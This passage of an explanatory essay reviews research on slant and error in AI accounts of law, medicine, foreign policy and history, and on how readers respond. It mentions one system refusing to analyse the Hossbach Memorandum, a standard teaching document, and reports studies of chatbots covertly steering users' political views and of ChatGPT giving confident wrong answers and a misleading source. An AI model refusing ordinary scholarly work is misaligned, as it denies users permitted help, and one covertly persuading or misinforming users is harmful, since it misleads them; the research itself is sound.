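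The rate of false legal information differed significantly between the cities, although all three have laws in English. In one answer about a defendant who flees before trial in Sydney, a model cited a provision on an unrelated subject. The problems came from a forum used largely by Americans, so they may have suited American law better even without place names. The models gave less consistent answers when they were wrong, so asking the same question several times might help users spot false answers, wherever they live.

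*CrossLex* (2026) extends this approach to other languages and legal traditions. It covers 55 legal issues under Chinese, Californian and German law, and its wrong answers include rules from another jurisdiction. A model that gives a German tenant the Californian rule would therefore fail, even if it stated that rule correctly.

Medical guidelines offer a clearer test because professional bodies in different countries sometimes give conflicting instructions. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline on brain or spine imaging disagreed with a French, British, Canadian or European one. GPT-o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30. When the researchers asked in French, the models still followed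 it in 24 to 26.

Those prompts didn't say where the patient was, so following American practice was not necessarily a mistake. It is more worrying that the models often failed to follow a foreign guideline when the prompt named it:

| Correct answers | American guideline named | Other guideline named | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 77% | 37% | 80% | 90% |
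| DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 30% | 50% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 30% | 63% | 80% |

Bazerbachi and colleagues think the main cause is almost certainly an imbalance in training text, since models from three continents erred in the same direction. They did not test this, and post-training could contribute. The models improved when given the full text, which shows that most of the failures came from not knowing the guideline rather than being unable to apply it. These are modern documents, so the result is weak evidence about old archives. But it suggests that a missing document can change practical advice, and that supplying the document can largely correct that advice.

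Asking in a language that is less common online doesn't necessarily lead to worse medical advice. *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* tested ChatGPT-4.5 on screening for colorectal cancer in several countries. When the questions were in English, its advice matched usual practice best in Italy and worst in Romania, but it did equally well when the questions were in Italian and Romanian. Asking in Romanian may have steered the model towards Romanian sources.

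Foreign policy has no agreed guideline, so researchers compare the advice models give different countries. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, presented models with diplomatic crises and recorded how aggressive their recommendations were. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a summary from CSIS, the Washington think tank where some of the researchers work, reports that all eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. The models also differed in how often they favoured escalation overall, which CSIS thinks likely comes from their training text and fine-tuning. The difference between countries could reflect how writers have described those countries' past use of force, but nobody has traced it to particular texts.

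Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, used stricter controls. They invented conflicts set in the future, then swapped the names of the attacking and attacked countries while keeping every other fact the same. Seven models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, and defend each side. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 (no difference) to 15.

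Every model treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontroversial pairs. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. Some of it came from models rejecting the scenario. Qwen3.5-122B did so for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension.

Treatment was most uneven on average for China and Taiwan (5.3) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.2), and least uneven for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.9). If scarce text caused the unevenness, obscure conflicts should have scored worst. Abboud and colleagues suggest that prominent conflicts appear more often in training text or set off safeguards. But a model can treat two countries alike without understanding either. It may apply the same generic reasoning to both Ethiopia and Eritrea because it has learned little about their dispute.

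### Historical analogies

Decision-makers often reason from a single past case. Margaret Thatcher, for example, argued for intervention by comparing Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with the Munich Agreement. If an adviser knows only a few wars well, those wars may shape the advice, and gaps in the digitized record could limit a model's choice of past cases in the same way.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, tested how models choose analogies. They used 20 events with a widely accepted parallel, such as Covid-19 and the influenza pandemic of 1918, and 160 events without one. The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, both long out of date. The researchers scored each analogy on topic, background, process and result, then added up the four scores:

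score = Σ *w* × *a* × max(0.35 − *l*, 0)

Here *a* is a rating from 1 to 4 of how similar the events are in substance, *l* is the proportion of words their descriptions share, and *w* is a weight. The weights are largest for process and result. If two events are rated 3 and their descriptions share 10% of their words, that part of the score is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 before weighting. If the descriptions share 20%, it falls to 0.45.

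The formula penalises shared words because models tended to pick events involving the same country or people, which Li and colleagues call stereotyping. Asking a model to criticise and revise its suggestions reduced this tendency. But a parallel from the same country is sometimes the best one, and the penalty would lower its score.

The wording of the question could also change the answer. The model compared the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 to the storming of the Bastille when the description presented it as a protest in defence of democracy, and to the Reichstag fire when the description presented it as an attack on democracy. It compared Edward Snowden's leaks to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War leaked in 1971, whether the description was favourable or hostile.

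In most of their methods, the researchers checked the suggested events against Wikipedia to catch invented ones. This check could also exclude neglected history, because a real uprising without an article there would presumably fail it, even if it were the closest parallel.

The study doesn't count analogies by region or century, and nobody has compared models' choices with what libraries have scanned. Researchers could describe a crisis in an invented country to a model and ask many times for the closest historical parallel. If almost every answer came from Europe or the United States, they could then give the model accounts of similar crises elsewhere and see whether it chose them. If it still chose Munich, supplying more documents would not be enough to correct the skew.

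## Experiments on how readers take AI accounts of history

A slanted account of the past does little harm if readers notice the slant and discount it. Researchers can test whether readers do this by randomly assigning them different accounts and comparing their opinions afterwards. None of the experiments below traced a slant to what libraries had scanned, so they show how people respond to slanted accounts in general.

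### Summaries of a strike and a student protest

In the closest test, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events from American history, either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for universities to teach the histories of students of color, which led many universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

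GPT-4o wrote the default summaries as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers first gave it survey answers with that leaning and presented them as its own opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

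| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Even this result is fragile, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analyzed each group separately. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points.

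The experiment shows that the two accounts left readers with slightly different opinions. Because Wikipedia has a viewpoint too, it doesn't show which account was skewed. It also doesn't show where GPT-4o's framing came from.

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how many facts readers remembered, apparently using the same sample. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than Wikipedia readers, perhaps because the sentences were shorter and easier to read. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also remembered more than Wikipedia readers, so people can learn the facts well from a summary that also sways their opinions.

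Very short texts can have a similar influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four public debates. Those who saw an AI summary ended up with views closer to its position than those who saw none.

In all these studies, the researchers chose what people read. Influence in ordinary use may be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36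 standard deviations. The main obstacle was lack of opportunity, since 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the policy.

History may differ in this respect, because someone who asks a chatbot about the Seattle strike has already chosen the subject and will be exposed to any slant in the answer. But few people are likely to ask about any one event, and nobody knows whether small slants on many events add up.

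### Talking to a model of 1930

Yakura and colleagues found the largest effect on beliefs about the past in the experiment for which they wrote the unfinished sentences about contraception, married women's jobs and other contested subjects. They tested whether talking to talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, would weaken the "illusion of moral decline", a common tendency to believe that people used to be more moral than they are now.

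They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model, then guessed how it would complete four of the sentences and why. They had up to three attempts at each, with feedback, and chatted again at the end. Before and after, they rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The main measure was

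perceived change = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

so a negative number means that the participant saw a decline.

| | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Perceived change | −0.80 | +0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

On average, the talkie group no longer saw a decline. Its score moved 0.79 points further than the GPT-5.5 group's, or 0.56 standard deviations. On a second question, about how well people lived up to their values, the difference was 0.61 points, or 0.39 standard deviations. Ratings of how much people today value morality hardly moved in either group, so the talkie group had lowered its opinion of the past. Its members were not significantly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say they had reconsidered their own values.

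Yakura and colleagues warn that the two models differ in much more than the date of their training text. GPT-5.5 is larger and more capable, and writes in a different style. Replacing it with talkie's web-trained twin would remove several of these differences. Participants also knew which kind of model they were using, so some of the effect could come from believing they were talking to the past. They gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation, and nobody has checked whether the change lasts.

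Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell slightly more in the talkie group, although talkie has no information about that period. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their rating for 1930 adjusted their ratings for the years in between to match. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about.

Participants revised their view of everybody alive a century ago after talking to a model of what some people had published, even though a comprehension check had confirmed that they understood what the model was trained on. Their new belief may be closer to the truth, since surveys taken over several decades show little sign of moral decline. But a model trained on a differently skewed archive could presumably have shifted their views just as easily in another direction.

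### Whether readers notice a slant

Noticing a slant may not be enough to resist it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure subjects, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, with versions of GPT-3.5. Without telling participants, they had instructed some versions to take a liberal or conservative line. Opinions tended to move toward the model's line, even when it went against the participant's own party. People who recognised the bias moved about as much as those who didn't, while people who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. Both comparisons are correlational. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study is still informative about how people use chatbots. Most participants treated the model as a reference work, with about 81% of their opening questions asking what the subject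 was.

AI prose may seem neutral partly because it is often more restrained than the text it summarizes. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that 41,331 news summaries by three AI-powered browsers were broadly accurate, with less political bias and less negative emotion than the original articles. The calm tone can also mislead readers. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of social media in which AI summaries made readers think polarized discussions were balanced. A summary of a bitter historical dispute could have the same effect, though the study didn't test this.

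Readers don't seem to trust text more when they know an AI wrote it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the same information either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results, and participants trusted the AI version less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a similar effect in a representative British sample, but also cites earlier experiments in which labels made no significant difference to credibility.

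### Labels, links and warnings

Readers can't tell from an AI label which way a text leans. In their history experiment, Karell and colleagues told half the readers whether a person or an AI had written the summaries they read, and this made no significant difference to how much readers of the AI versions remembered.

Li and Aral found that links to sources made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were broken or invented. Readers can check sources, but the mere presence of links seems to have reassured them. Trust fell when passages were highlighted according to how confident the model was, even where its confidence was high.

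Warnings have worked better, at least against deliberate persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the model would argue made no measurable difference.

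This may not carry over to history. According to the researchers, the notice worked by alerting people to an intention to persuade, but a model can repeat the view of a governor's office without anyone intending it. A general warning can also make people discount accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT corrected people's beliefs 28% less when they were told it was biased against their party.

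### A historian's case reports

Specialists sometimes notice errors that the participants in these experiments would have missed. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. ChatGPT first named Julius Streicher, the publisher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. In the same session, it cited a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, which Waddington confirmed. In a later session, it said Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr.

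All four answers sounded equally confident. Waddington, who teaches history at Leeds, needed prior knowledge of the subject to judge their accuracy. A student might have accepted the wrong author and never found the diary entry, and might have been reassured by the link, as Li and Aral's participants were.

Waddington, like Desai and colleagues, sees training data as an archive, and adds that models reproduce its omissions in fluent prose. One example only partly fits this view. In June 2025, four leading models described good forest management without mentioning Indigenous practices, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington asked about the omission, the models supplied the missing material, so they had access to it but had left it out by default. Scanning more documents might therefore not have changed their first answers. Other failures have different causes. For example,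 one system refused to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a standard teaching document on Nazi foreign policy, probably because of a safety rule.

These reports are weaker evidence than the experiments. Waddington selected the failures and doesn't say how many sessions went well, so the reports give no error rate. The same tools also led Waddington to Japanese foreign ministry records the historian hadn't known about. But the reports point to a gap in the experiments, which mostly measured how readers reacted to what a text contained. Hardly anyone has measured whether readers notice what a text leaves out.

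### Archive assistants and "instant history"

Finola Finn and Donal Khosrowi argue that connecting a model to an archive can create a new problem, even though its answers then cite real documents. The assistants that some archives now offer both find documents and answer questions, and their designers often don't clearly separate the two functions. The European Parliament's assistant, for example, is called "Ask the EP Archives", and one of its suggested questions is what the Maastricht Treaty was.

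A historian answering that question would choose sources by a stated criterion, ask who wrote them and why, and compare the result with other research, whereas an assistant goes straight from a few documents to an answer. Finn and Khosrowi fear that users will come to see archives as complete and history as something they can simply extract from them. Their evidence that this is happening is thin, mainly news coverage and social media comments. One person welcomed the Parliament's assistant for making history available in a way that was "not filtered, not opinionated".

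Finn and Khosrowi also consider the best objection, that none of this is new. Unreliable histories have always existed, and many people never knew that archives were selective, so an assistant can hardly destroy their understanding of that. They reply that people used to be able to ignore the historian's work fairly safely, because a competent historian had done it. Now people may rely in the same way on software that is more error-prone and harder to inspect.

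The claim about errors is getting weaker as models improve, and most users would otherwise have consulted an encyclopedia or nothing, not a historian. The point about inspection is stronger, because a reader can find out which archives a historian visited and what else the historian has argued, but can't easily learn why an assistant picked one document over another. An experiment could test the main claim by giving some people an assistant's answer and others only the list of documents it used, then asking both groups how much of the archive they thought was represented in what they read.

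Finn and Khosrowi would like archives to call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. They doubt that the usual disclaimers about possible errors help much, because users often don't know enough to spot them.

### What a neutral account could be

Developers who want to avoid a slant need some idea of what an unslanted account would look like. One option is to let readers decide. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as gun control. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the average approval of the two sides, from 0 to 1, their method first discards any answer that another answer beats with one side without losing approval from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest

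|*s*₁ − *s*₂|

On average, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with the more conservative side of an issue and 0.72 with the more liberal side. When GPT-5.4 wrote one paragraph for each side, the scores were 0.68 and 0.69. Grok's ordinary answers were just as even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both sides liked them less than GPT-5.4's two-paragraph answers, so going by these averages the method would discard them.

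Some participants rejected the idea of balance. One, writing about school vouchers, said there were not "two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, and their method suits history less well because readers can't mark an answer down for leaving out a group they have never heard of, and people from 1919 can't rate it.

For historical accounts, neutrality could instead mean representing views in the same proportions as the record, giving each side equal space, or saying what the record is missing. These approaches can produce very different accounts of the Seattle strike. Suppose a model has 100 scanned reports of the strike (the numbers here are invented). Eighty are from newspapers and officials who opposed it, 20 are from the labor press, and none are from workers outside the unions. A user asks for 500 words on whether the strike was justified.

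A model that mirrors the digitized record gives 400 words to the strike's opponents and 100 to the strikers. If a library then scans 60 more labor papers, the split becomes 250 to 250, although nothing about 1919 has changed. Mirroring everything printed, as the proportional yardstick for newspaper collections does, would avoid this shift, but it requires a list of what was printed.

A model that gives two sides equal room writes 250 words for each from the start, but someone still has to decide what the sides are. If union members who supported the strikers' demands but opposed a general strike count as a third side, each side gets about 167 words. Equal room also makes no sense for plain facts, such as how many people stopped work.

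A model that discloses gaps in its sources might present both views, then add that four-fifths of its reports came from opponents and none from workers outside the unions. It would still need one of the other rules to decide how to divide the rest of its answer between the two views. But this is the only one of the three rules that would show the user that the evidence is lopsided.

Judging by the ratings Stray and colleagues collected, readers would probably prefer the version that divides its space equally, and they could not tell that half of it rested on 20 reports. It is unknown whether a note about missing sources would change anyone's mind. The warnings in the experiments above concerned motives and bias, and none mentioned an absent group.

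A chatbot that relies only on its training text could seldom write such a note accurately, because developers rarely record where that text came from. An archive assistant could do so more easily. Finn and Khosrowi cite 2024 figures showing that the European Parliament's assistant based each answer on at most ten documents, chosen from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. They want archives to state such information at the outset. Users would then know that 95% of the files could not have affected the answer.
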